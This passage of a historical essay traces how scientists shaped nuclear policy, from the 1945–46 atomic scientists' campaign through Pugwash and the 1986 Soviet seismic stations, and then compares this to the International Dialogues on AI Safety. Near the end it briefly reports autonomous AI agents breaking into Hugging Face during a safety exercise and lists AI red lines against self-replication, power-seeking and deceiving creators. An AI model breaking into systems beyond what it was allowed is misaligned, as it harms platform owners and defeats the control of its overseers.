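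Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence tried to calm the protest with a telegram on October 11 that called the bill the result of "well-informed and experienced consideration". The telegram annoyed the younger scientists, who had expected these men to represent them. Herbert Anderson, a physicist visiting Chicago from Los Alamos, wrote that his confidence in the three was shaken and that he believed someone had duped them. Los Alamos remained divided. Oppenheimer had let his scientists talk freely to one another during the war, and many still trusted him. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had worked under strict compartmentalization and wanted no more military rules.

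By mid-October several scientists were working out of a Washington hotel. Their protests persuaded the House committee to hold a second day of hearings, and this time scientists dominated it. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that complaints had flooded the committee and that some scientists talked of breaking army security rules to force a showdown. By the end of the month the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to meet senators three times a week. These groups founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, and ran it from a small office with volunteers. Of the 23 delegates there in November, only six were 35 or older. In December the Chicago group started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited.

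The movement's slogan was "No secret; no defense; world control", meaning that other countries would soon work out how to make a bomb, that nothing could reliably stop one, and that nations would therefore have to control the technology jointly. Physicists could speak with authority on the first two points, but the third was a political conclusion. Compton thought they should make such arguments only as citizens, and complained privately that "some of our scientific boys" were confusing matters by talking to congressmen. About two hundred supporters of the bill in California, including Oppenheimer, signed their letter to Congress as private citizens. The activists didn't separate their roles as scientists and citizens, because they thought that having built the bomb obliged them to warn people about its consequences.

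The House committee softened the bill in late October, but opposition kept growing. Truman's administration withdrew its support in November, and by December the Senate would not discuss the bill. This is unusually good evidence that experts changed a decision, because the government and the scientists began on opposite sides, the bill's sponsors expected it to pass quickly, and the government changed its position during the campaign. But the scientists were very lucky in their timing. They were among the few people in the country who understood the most talked-about invention in the world, no law yet governed it, and, as von Hippel writes, members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet them.

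### From the McMahon bill to the Atomic Energy Act

The scientists now needed a bill they could support. Brien McMahon, an ambitious young senator from Connecticut, chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, and most of its early witnesses were scientists. They taught the senators nuclear physics, believing that politicians who understood the science would make better policy. When McMahon introduced his own bill on December 20, it met all the scientists' objections to the May–Johnson bill. A full-time civilian commission would own the production of nuclear explosives and license other uses of atomic energy. It would also have to spread scientific information, and international agreements would override the law.

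The Federation's witness told the committee in January that more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers supported the bill. Truman endorsed a civilian commission at the end of the month. Navy Secretary James Forrestal, the only serious opponent at the hearings, complained that the bill gave the armed services no formal link to the commission.

On February 16, 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The police had arrested 22 people on charges that included passing information about the bomb. Letters to Congress in favour of the bill almost stopped. Groves said that "irresponsible scientists" and Senate hearings had let out more information in four weeks than had leaked in the entire war. In March, Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board that could examine every matter before the commission.

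Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington to try to change this amendment. He met General Dwight Eisenhower, the army chief of staff, who turned out to favour limits on the military's role. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness and Vandenberg rewrote the amendment so that the board dealt only with military applications. Some of the scientists thought Hogness could have got more, but they did not oppose the new wording.

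They had less success on secrecy. In April the section entitled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". McMahon's original text had left atomic information open unless the commission restricted it, but the new text restricted it unless the commission released it. The Federation's leaders decided to help get the bill passed despite their objections. The Senate approved it on June 1. In the House, opponents accused its scientific supporters of disloyalty, and members added 71 amendments before passing it by 265 votes to 79. The scientists then lobbied the conference committee that reconciled the two versions. The committee removed a House provision for military members of the commission but kept wide powers for the FBI and a death penalty. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1.

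| | May–Johnson bill | McMahon bill as introduced | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run atomic energy | Part-time commission and a full-time administrator, possibly an officer | Full-time civilian commission | Full-time civilian commission |
| Military role | Officers could hold the top posts | No formal link | Liaison committee, limited to military applications |
| Scientific information | Commission could ban release | Open unless restricted | Restricted unless released |
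| Heaviest penalty for leaks | Thirty years in prison | No more than under the Espionage Act | Death, for deliberate leaks |
| International agreements | Made no allowance for them | Would override the law | Still possible |

The scientists had won on civilian control, which their public campaign had emphasised, but lost on secrecy, which affected their own work more directly. The Act's heaviest penalty was harsher than that in the bill they had defeated. The Act also ended the atomic partnership with Britain, although Roosevelt had promised Churchill at Hyde Park that it would continue after the war.

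The Atomic Energy Commission lasted until 1975, and a civilian department still owns the American weapons laboratories. The campaign therefore left a permanent institution, the highest of the four levels of influence. But a civilian commission did not have to share the scientists' priorities. By 1948 Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, was furious with the commission and wrote to its chairman. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, quotes his complaint that it was reluctant to do anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces".

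### The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

Most of the activists cared more about international control than about who ran the laboratories at home. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the American government needed a plan to present to it. The State Department gave the task to a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official. Acheson's committee appointed five consultants: Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer began by teaching his colleagues nuclear physics for two days, much as the activists had taught the senators.

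The consultants finished in March 1946 and concluded that inspection alone would fail, because if each country ran its own uranium mines and enrichment plants, its rivals would never trust the inspectors to catch every diversion to weapons. They proposed instead that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of production and leave only the safer activities to national governments. If a country then seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once what it intended and have time to respond. Franck's committee had suggested milder controls in 1945, such as rationing uranium ore or keeping an exact account of every pound mined.

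Scientists had a large part in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, but it was mainly the work of Oppenheimer, who had kept his distance from the movement. The movement's activists contributed less directly. In November 1945 they had begun technical studies of inspection, and a War Department committee that included several of them took over the studies in January. Others advised private groups that were drafting treaties. The activists also wrote for the public. Their book *One World or None* includes essays by Bohr, Einstein, Szilard, Oppenheimer and the head of the army air forces, according to Wellcome Collection's catalogue.

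Some scientists went much further than the consultants. Inkstick, an online magazine on security policy, reports that four scientists at Oak Ridge wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics to ask about setting up a world government, to which every nation would surrender the power to declare war and keep an army. They received more than a hundred replies. Hardly any government would have considered giving up these powers, and the movement never settled on how much sovereignty nations would have to surrender under its plans.

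Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan. Baruch, who took his closest advisers from business and banking, kept the international authority but added punishments for violators, and he insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The plan he presented in June 1946 would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks first, then setting up a control system. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before it could check anyone else's. The commission approved the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The talks continued without result until 1948.

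Baruch's treatment of the veto gave the Soviet government an easy reason to refuse, but Acheson and Lilienthal's version would probably have failed as well. Both versions required international managers inside Soviet industry and let the Americans keep their bombs during the transition. Stalin had also made building his own bomb a top priority after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who studied the episode for lessons about AI, judge in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that failure was "overdetermined". The two governments expected different things from an agreement, had conflicting interests around the world, and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. By mid-1946, they write, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement.

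The scientists could do little about any of this. In the fight over May–Johnson they needed to persuade a few dozen members of Congress, who answered to voters and read the newspapers. Drueding notes that they had no comparable way to change policy abroad, and American public opinion could not put pressure on Stalin. Bohr had believed that an earlier approach to the Soviet Union might have made the difference. It might have reduced the mistrust, but Soviet intelligence had already told Stalin about the project, so he would have learned little from the offer except that the West was willing to make it.

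### Why the movement declined

Membership figures are unreliable. Drueding found the size of the local associations hard to estimate, and the Federation's 1,500 scientists and engineers were supporters of a bill who may not all have joined the Federation or a local association. Funding was uncertain. Einstein chaired an Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists to raise funds, and in May 1946 he appealed by telegram for $200,000 for a national public education campaign. By 1950 money troubles and political pressure had largely shut the movement down.

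The campaign had started to weaken much earlier. Public support for the McMahon bill had collapsed in February 1946, and the United Nations talks had effectively failed by the end of that year. The Federation depended on volunteers in their twenties and thirties who had interrupted their careers, and many of them returned to research and teaching once the Act had passed. Von Hippel, a physicist who has himself worked on arms control, dates the loss of influence to when these scientists returned to their careers and public interest faded.

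Most of the loyalty investigations came later, though there were early signs. In the summer of 1946 the National Committee on Atomic Information, the movement's educational arm, dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher. The committee denied that the reason was political, but Drueding concludes from FBI files that its leaders wanted to remove any possible communist influence. From 1947 scientists who had been active in the movement or in left-wing causes found it harder to get the security clearances their work required. Edward Condon, one of the movement's leading physicists, was director of the National Bureau of Standards. The House Un-American Activities Committee pursued him for years over supposed links to spies, but nobody ever proved anything against him. Lists in the army's files sort the signers of Szilard's petition into "Important" and "Not Important", and few of them went on working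 in the weapons industry.

The Soviet test of 1949 made matters worse, since many politicians believed that only a leak could explain it. In 1950 the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed that he had given the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb. He had belonged to the British team at Los Alamos, not to the American movement, but the FBI increased its surveillance of scientists who favoured arms control. The movement instructed its members in memos to separate their political opinions from scientific facts, a distinction Compton had asked for in 1945. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954.

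Historians have told this story in two quite different ways. The standard account is Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), which follows the campaign almost day by day through letters, archives and interviews. Smith lived at Los Alamos during the war, where her husband was a metallurgist, and she writes with sympathy for nearly everyone. Drueding relies on her heavily but objects to her portrait of Oppenheimer as a "helpful elder statesman", because he often tried to quiet the activists. Smith's book is the better guide to how the scientists won, but it ends in 1947 and so covers only the beginning of the decline.

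Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety*, a 1999 book on scientists and anticommunism, gives the decline much more attention and partly blames the scientists themselves. As Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* summarises her argument, the Federation succeeded in 1945–46 because its members organised publicly and asserted their right to be heard. As anticommunism grew, scientists began to negotiate behind closed doors for limited goals. This seemed to moderate the purge at first, but eventually left them without significant influence on security policy. Most of those under investigation insisted that they were loyal but did not challenge the system of investigation.

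Wang's evidence on the investigations is strong, and it explains why the movement did not recover when the hydrogen bomb gave it a new cause in 1950. Her contrast between public and private tactics is less convincing as an explanation of how the scientists lost influence. They were still campaigning loudly in the spring of 1946 when Congress rewrote the information rules against them, and they won their concession on the military board through Hogness's private talks with Eisenhower and Vandenberg. Public campaigning had not brought international control any closer either. The movement's chances of influencing policy had shrunk while it was at its most vocal, and the retreat that Wang criticises came later, when its members had more to lose and fewer allies in Congress. The *Bulletin* kept publishing, but the Federation remained weak until the mathematician Jeremy Stone revived it in 1970.

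## Pugwash and talks between scientists of rival states

The atomic scientists of 1945 could lobby senators but had no way to persuade anyone in Moscow. From 1957, some of them met Soviet colleagues at private conferences, where each side could try its arguments on the other. Diplomats use the term "track-two talks" for unofficial meetings like these between experts of rival states who can report back to their governments.

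Scientists from one country present an argument to scientists from a rival country, who check it for mistakes. If they find it sound, they take it home to officials who trust them and who might have dismissed it as a trick if it had come from a foreign government. This method suits technical questions, such as whether a decoy will fool a radar, because the answers are the same in both countries.

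Governments sometimes welcome these talks because officials can't easily explore new ideas themselves. Von Hippel explained in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that a government agency may limit its own options by making an experimental proposal, whereas scientists who speak only for themselves don't commit the government to anything. He wrote that sympathetic officials see these scientists as scouts who explore technical questions before the government's own experts take them up.

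### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the first conference

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over an inhabited atoll and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in Britain, began to study the radioactivity from such tests. According to *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023), his calculations showed that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity. Rotblat had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos but left in 1944, after American intelligence concluded that Germany had no serious bomb project. By his own account, he had also heard General Groves tell a dinner party that the bomb's new purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

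Rotblat helped the philosopher Bertrand Russell find eminent scientists to endorse a statement on the danger of nuclear war. Albert Einstein agreed to sign shortly before he died. Russell read out the statement, known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, in London on July 9, 1955. Kraft and Sachse, in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count eleven signatories, including the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist. Only one, Leopold Infeld of Poland, came from the Eastern bloc, and no Soviet scientist signed. The signatories asked people to consider how to prevent a war rather than how their own side could win one, and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger.

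They first met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had offered to host them. The meetings became the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and Rotblat was their first secretary general. Pugwash had no mass membership. A small committee ran it between conferences, and people attended by invitation and did not represent their countries. Most participants avoided publicity. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the reviewer Lodovica Clavarino writes that few citizens or scholars had heard of Pugwash before it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat in 1995.

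In practice, the rule about individuals was flexible. American participants sometimes kept in close touch with the White House, because Soviet scientists took them more seriously if they seemed to have influence there. At the Moscow conference in late 1960, the Americans included Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, who both joined President Kennedy's White House staff a few weeks later. The conference gave the Soviet hosts a chance to meet members of the next administration before it took office.

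The Moscow conference also began a long discussion of the "minimum deterrent", a proposal that the two superpowers keep a small number of nuclear weapons while everyone disarmed, so that no country could gain by hiding a few bombs. In 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, made a similar proposal at the United Nations. Pugwash (1964) claimed in its newsletter that there was "little doubt" its conferences had inspired him, but it was judging its own influence, and Gromyko could have got the idea elsewhere.

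Japanese scientists at Pugwash wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and objected to the Americans and Russians taking deterrence as the starting point for discussion. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University who has studied Pugwash in Soviet archives, says that the Soviet participants did not at first accept mutual deterrence either. They saw nothing wrong with trying to shoot down American missiles, and it took the Americans years to persuade them otherwise.

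### Ruina and Gell-Mann's proposal on missile defences

In January 1964 Pugwash met in Udaipur, India. Three Americans brought a paper on the dangers of putting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems around cities. They were Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency; Carl Kaysen, who had just left the White House, where he was deputy to the national security adviser; and Murray Gell-Mann, a leading particle physicist.

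A country deters attack by being able to strike back, so it will fear a rival's missile defences even though they only destroy incoming weapons. It will then build more missiles, or fit them with decoys. The Americans based their case on the "exchange ratio", which compares what the defender must spend with what the attacker must spend to cancel the defence. If attacking is cheaper, a determined opponent can always get through, and both countries end up with larger arsenals and no more safety. The Americans therefore proposed a treaty to limit ABM systems.

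As a courtesy, the authors showed the paper to the Soviet delegation before anyone else. In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, an interview recorded in 1997, Gell-Mann described the response at breakfast the next morning. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, recalled Niels Bohr's remark that a correct theory in physics now had to be crazy. He said the paper did very well by that standard because it was "completely crazy". The Americans tried not to laugh when he added that ordinary Muscovites stopped him in the street to ask for protection from American missiles, and that a government that refused to protect them would not get a single vote at the next election.

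The public statement from the Udaipur conference, printed in Pugwash's newsletter (1964), discussed at length the minimum deterrent, the spread of nuclear weapons and aid to poor countries, but did not mention missile defence. So the conference's most important idea stayed out of the press, and the Soviet scientists could think about it without having already rejected it in public.

That summer Gell-Mann attended a physics conference in Dubna, north of Moscow. Millionshchikov, who worked in a different field and had no part in the programme, came through the cafeteria looking for him. In another recording from Web of Stories, an archive of interviews, Gell-Mann says Millionshchikov reminded him of the paper, told him "it's not so crazy", and left for Moscow. Gell-Mann took this to mean somebody had got the idea into the Soviet establishment.

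The discussion moved to smaller groups. Gell-Mann recalled in *A meeting in Moscow* that Kaysen went to Moscow with two Harvard chemists, Paul Doty and George Kistiakowsky, to talk to senior figures in Soviet science and, he thought, one member of the Politburo. Doty and Millionshchikov organised a Soviet-American study group separate from the main conferences, and some of its members advised their governments. Von Hippel credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government.

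But the Soviet government took much longer to persuade than the scientists. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, put the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin rejected it. Gell-Mann, in *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, blamed the remaining delay on the war in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. He also placed the Glassboro summit in 1965, so his dates are unreliable even if his story about the breakfast is accurate. The two countries signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, eight years after Udaipur.

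There is Soviet evidence that the talks helped. Shortly before he died in 1972, Millionshchikov drafted a report to the Academy in which, von Hippel writes, he credited these informal discussions for the ABM Treaty and other agreements. Evangelista, who found the report in the archives, points out that it was meant to justify continued government support for Pugwash. Eleven years later a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* reports that they recalled how American physicists had convinced senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that missile defence would be futile and would feed the arms race. These accounts make it very likely that the Americans changed the minds of influential Soviet scientists. They are weaker evidence that the talks influenced the Politburo, which by 1972 was also facing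 an American ABM system and had good reason to want limits on it.

### The seismic stations of 1986

The 1983 letter came from the Committee of Soviet Scientists, which the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had set up after President Reagan announced his own plan for missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Velikhov had succeeded Millionshchikov at the Academy and Artsimovich as head of the fusion programme. He hoped American scientists would help persuade Washington with the argument they had once made to Moscow.

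Velikhov had little success with that, but he gained unusual access at home. In December 1984 the Communist Party's Central Committee invited him to accompany Mikhail Gorbachev on a trip to Britain. Gorbachev became leader three months later, and Velikhov became one of his close advisers. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan declined.

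Verification had long been an obstacle to a full test ban. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, partly because American weapons laboratories had said that instruments outside the Soviet Union might mistake a small explosion for an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors and monitoring stations on Soviet soil, which the Soviet government considered too intrusive.

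At a conference in Copenhagen in the autumn of 1985, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private group could do the monitoring. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was developing a similar plan and wrote to both leaders. The Soviet foreign ministry turned him down. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists advised him to go through the Soviet Academy instead, and in March 1986 an Academy delegation welcomed the idea.

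The next month von Hippel joined a group of foreign parliamentarians visiting the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. They exchanged polite statements over tea and left. Von Hippel then took them to see Velikhov, who began by asking whether they had any good ideas. By the end of the conversation the two physicists had agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow in May.

Several groups brought plans to the workshop. Two needed the Reagan administration's cooperation, so the NRDC's private plan was chosen. Velikhov had said in Copenhagen that such a project needed nobody's permission, but he still spent a weekend getting the Soviet government's approval before he signed. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on July 9 and began setting up three stations around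 the main Soviet test site. They chose instruments that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, because explosions stand out better at those frequencies. In 1979 a Norwegian array had detected a half-kiloton Soviet test at high frequencies while waves from a distant earthquake hid it at lower ones.

In August the House of Representatives passed a measure to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and his co-authors link the vote to the stations, though one of them had run the project and another had helped arrange it. The Senate took six more years to agree to a moratorium, which President George H. W. Bush signed into law in 1992. Von Hippel also believes the project had more political effect than Gorbachev's moratorium, because it showed the Soviet Union would accept monitoring inside its borders. The stations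 are clearer evidence of the scientists' influence than the ABM talks, because the foreign ministry had refused Cochran's proposal and the scientists got permission by another route within months. But they did not have to change Gorbachev's aim, since he had already stopped testing and wanted the Americans to believe it.

### Evangelista's argument

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the fullest case that these contacts mattered, drawing on Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers. He studied Soviet decisions on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to the early Yeltsin years. He concluded that foreign contacts were sometimes crucial in steering Soviet leaders towards moderate responses, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

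In one of his cases, the Committee of Soviet Scientists studied Reagan's plan for SDI and found that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based defence with countermeasures that cost much less. It advised Gorbachev against building a similar system. Von Hippel thinks the committee had a negligible direct effect on the American debate but helped to persuade Gorbachev, who announced that he would rely on countermeasures. His announcement undercut American supporters of SDI, who had been warning that the Soviet Union would deploy such a system first if the United States did not.

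Evangelista's argument depends on how centralised the state is. In a centralised state, outsiders have little access to policymaking because a handful of people make the decisions and nobody can lobby them openly. But if an adviser persuades the leader, no parliament or rival agency can easily block the decision. Velikhov got approval for the seismic stations in a weekend, while the Americans who wanted a moratorium had allies in Congress from the start but waited until 1992. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) also found evidence for this within the Soviet Union, where political changes after 1989 left foreign activists and their Soviet allies freer to promote their policies but less able to get them carried out.

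This makes influence in a centralised state fast but precarious, because it depends on one leader and the few people who can reach him. A hardliner with the same access could move policy just as quickly in the other direction.

### Doubts about the contacts

Soviet delegates could not act independently of their government. Gell-Mann recalled that most of those at Udaipur were afraid to speak, while Millionshchikov could because he was in good standing with the Communist Party. After Kaysen and Doty complained in their Moscow hotel room about its quality, an Academy official whom Gell-Mann took for a KGB agent met them at the front desk and said he had heard they didn't like it. Party control also ruled out independent participation in Czechoslovakia, and the Chinese government directed its delegation. Clavarino notes that regimes could use the network as well as learn from it.

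The talks could be useful even though the Soviet state controlled its participants. Millionshchikov was useful to the Americans because the state trusted him. A Soviet scientist whom the party distrusted could have spoken more honestly but would have had nobody to report to. The main difficulty was telling whether a Soviet participant had changed his mind or was following new instructions, and Millionshchikov's message at Dubna could have reflected either.

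In the United States, critics called Pugwash a communist front, while Soviet hardliners accused it of serving Western imperialism. The US Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published a staff analysis of Pugwash in 1961. A second, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), examined Soviet attempts to influence the conferences. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade advisers to the government's new arms control agency to make separate contact with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Such suspicion limited the talks where they might have been most useful, because these advisers had direct access to officials.

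The hardest doubt to answer about the scientists' influence is that leaders may have had their own reasons to agree. In 1961 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told Khrushchev that most of the planned high-yield tests were unnecessary. Sakharov had as much access as any scientist could have, but Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like him. Khrushchev signed the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere two years later, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought the superpowers close to war.

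Economic pressure may likewise have done more than physicists to restrain Gorbachev. Brooks and Wohlforth complain in the journal *International Security* that scholars have built dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced Soviet policy but have produced only a few sketchy accounts of economic pressure. Others give the credit to Reagan. The publisher of *Unarmed Forces* acknowledges in its summary of the book that many observers consider the activists' influence negligible.

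Economic pressure explains why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons. It explains less well why he thought it was safe not to match SDI or why he let American seismologists into Kazakhstan. The scientists' advice on both questions was specific and timely. Pugwash (1976) was fairly modest about its own record. It claimed contributions to the 1963 test ban, the ABM Treaty and the ban on biological weapons, but said that after almost twenty years it had made "only little progress" in reducing the danger of nuclear war.

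### Western and Chinese AI scientists

The closest equivalent in AI is a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page lists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as participants. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Yao signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks from AI* lists past meetings up to July 2025.

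| Meeting | Main message of the published statement |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Governments and scientists should take global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | AI development needs "red lines" and international cooperation |
| Venice, 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good" |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Countries should cooperate against misalignment |

The Beijing red lines would prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves without human control, seek power, or deceive their creators. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out how governments might enforce them. Developers would have to show their national authorities that a system will not cross the lines, and countries could deny market access to companies that ignore the common standards. The article also calls for incident reporting and contingency plans.

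Like Pugwash, IDAIS brings together eminent scientists from rival powers, but it is best known for its public joint statements, whereas the ABM proposal circulated privately for years. A public statement can put a danger on the agenda, but it is less suitable for testing an idea that neither government is ready to discuss, because everyone who signs must be able to defend the statement at home.

The participants' access to officials also seems weaker, at least on the American side. Kaysen and Ruina had just held senior posts in Washington when they went to Udaipur. Hinton and Bengio work at Canadian universities, and neither has been a White House insider, though Bengio chairs an international scientific report on AI safety that many governments support. Yao is better placed in Beijing. Xi Jinping publicly answered a letter from him in June 2024, but the exchange was about his teaching and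 research and shows only that the leadership respects him. There is no public equivalent of Millionshchikov's report, in which an insider told his own government what the talks had achieved.

The two governments have meanwhile begun their own talks. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little followed. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to start talks between their governments on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and scheduled talks for November. The Americans call these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred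 term for AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, Beijing said it respected the American wording.

Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Bessent's suggested topics included autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. In November, Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quoted Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying that the countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He described the incident channel as still being set up.

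Some of this resembles what the IDAIS scientists had asked for, especially the testing and the incident reports. But neither government credits the scientists in the official remarks that these outlets report, and recent events offer a simpler explanation. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites that attack as an example of the danger. After the attack, both governments could have wanted a hotline without any advice from IDAIS. The scientists may still have influenced the agenda by helping to make loss of control a respectable subject in Beijing, but this is a guess.

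Experts VOA consulted expect modest results. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the two countries now allow, since China believes it can still catch up in AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree how serious an incident has to be before one warns the other, and they will probably need technical staff to run the channel. Seismologists faced a similar problem in deciding which tremors to count as possible nuclear tests. Soviet and American scientists discussed it for decades before their governments settled on an answer.

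## Arms controllers in government, from Sputnik to the ABM Treaty

The case against missile defences that Ruina, Kaysen and Gell-Mann took to Udaipur in 1964 was already familiar in Washington. American strategists and scientists had worked out its main ideas by about 1960, and several of them then joined the Kennedy administration.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, treats the arms controllers as an epistemic community in Haas's sense and credits them with a key role in nuclear arms control. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders based their expectations of one on theories and models that the experts supplied. Adler describes what followed as a kind of evolution. The experts produced new ideas (innovation), the American government based its policy on some of them (selection), and those ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and into the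 1972 ABM Treaty (diffusion).

Adler's community was American and had no international consensus behind it at the start. It was also less united than Haas's definition suggests, with several factions that agreed on some points and had common opponents, chiefly the strategists who thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war. Supporters of nuclear abolition and world government formed other groups, which had less influence on policy. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends Adler's study to effective altruists and describes the arms controllers as similar to their movement in many ways.

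### Sputnik and the president's scientists

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States, and many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind. Eisenhower was less alarmed than the press, but the armed services were proposing more missiles than he wanted to buy, and he needed advisers who could tell him which ones would work.

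*Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes President Eisenhower's response to Sputnik. A month after the launch, he moved a science committee from the Office of Defense Mobilization into the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became its chairman and Eisenhower's personal science adviser. Most of the committee's scientists had made their names working on radar or the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and had advised the military ever since. The first 18 members included Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, and Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT.

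PSAC broadened the advice Eisenhower received on nuclear testing, which had until then come mostly from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and scientists Strauss trusted. In June 1957 two of those scientists, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, told Eisenhower that further tests would lead to a "clean" bomb with almost no fallout. In spring 1958 a panel led by Bethe studied a test ban, and PSAC advised that a halt would favour the United States, which was ahead. Eisenhower agreed to technical talks with the Soviet Union that summer.

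PSAC seems to have changed the decision, but Eisenhower was already receptive. Adler's notes record him saying that there weren't "enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets" after a nuclear war. As staff director of the Gaither Committee, a 1957 government study, Wiesner had similarly become convinced that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union kept matching American efforts. So PSAC probably gave Eisenhower a technical case, which he couldn't have got from Strauss, for something he already half wanted.

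### How the theory developed

The physicists were only one part of the group. At the RAND Corporation, then working mainly for the air force, the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter had shown how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. Thomas Schelling, an economist, was using game theory to study how enemies bargain when both have something to lose. Many of the physicists had worked on air defence. By 1956 contributors to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* were already discussing how to make a nuclear stalemate safer, since abolition seemed unlikely.

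The Surprise Attack Conference, which ten governments held in Geneva in November and December 1958, brought these people together. The American delegation, which included Wiesner and Wohlstetter, came ready to discuss radars, inspection and warning times, while the Soviet delegation wanted to discuss troop cuts and a nuclear-free zone in central Europe. According to Johan Holst, a Norwegian scholar whom Adler cites, the Western experts often said they expected to convince the other side by logical argument. After six weeks the delegations still had not agreed on an agenda.

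The conference was more useful to the Americans who had prepared for it. They had first asked how inspectors could warn of an attack, and found that a warning would help little if the weapons could not survive the attack. Two years later, Harvard and MIT started a joint faculty seminar on arms control. Schelling, Wiesner, the chemist Paul Doty and the political scientist Henry Kissinger took part. There, economists could ask physicists whether a scheme would work, and the physicists learned to think about what an opponent would do next.

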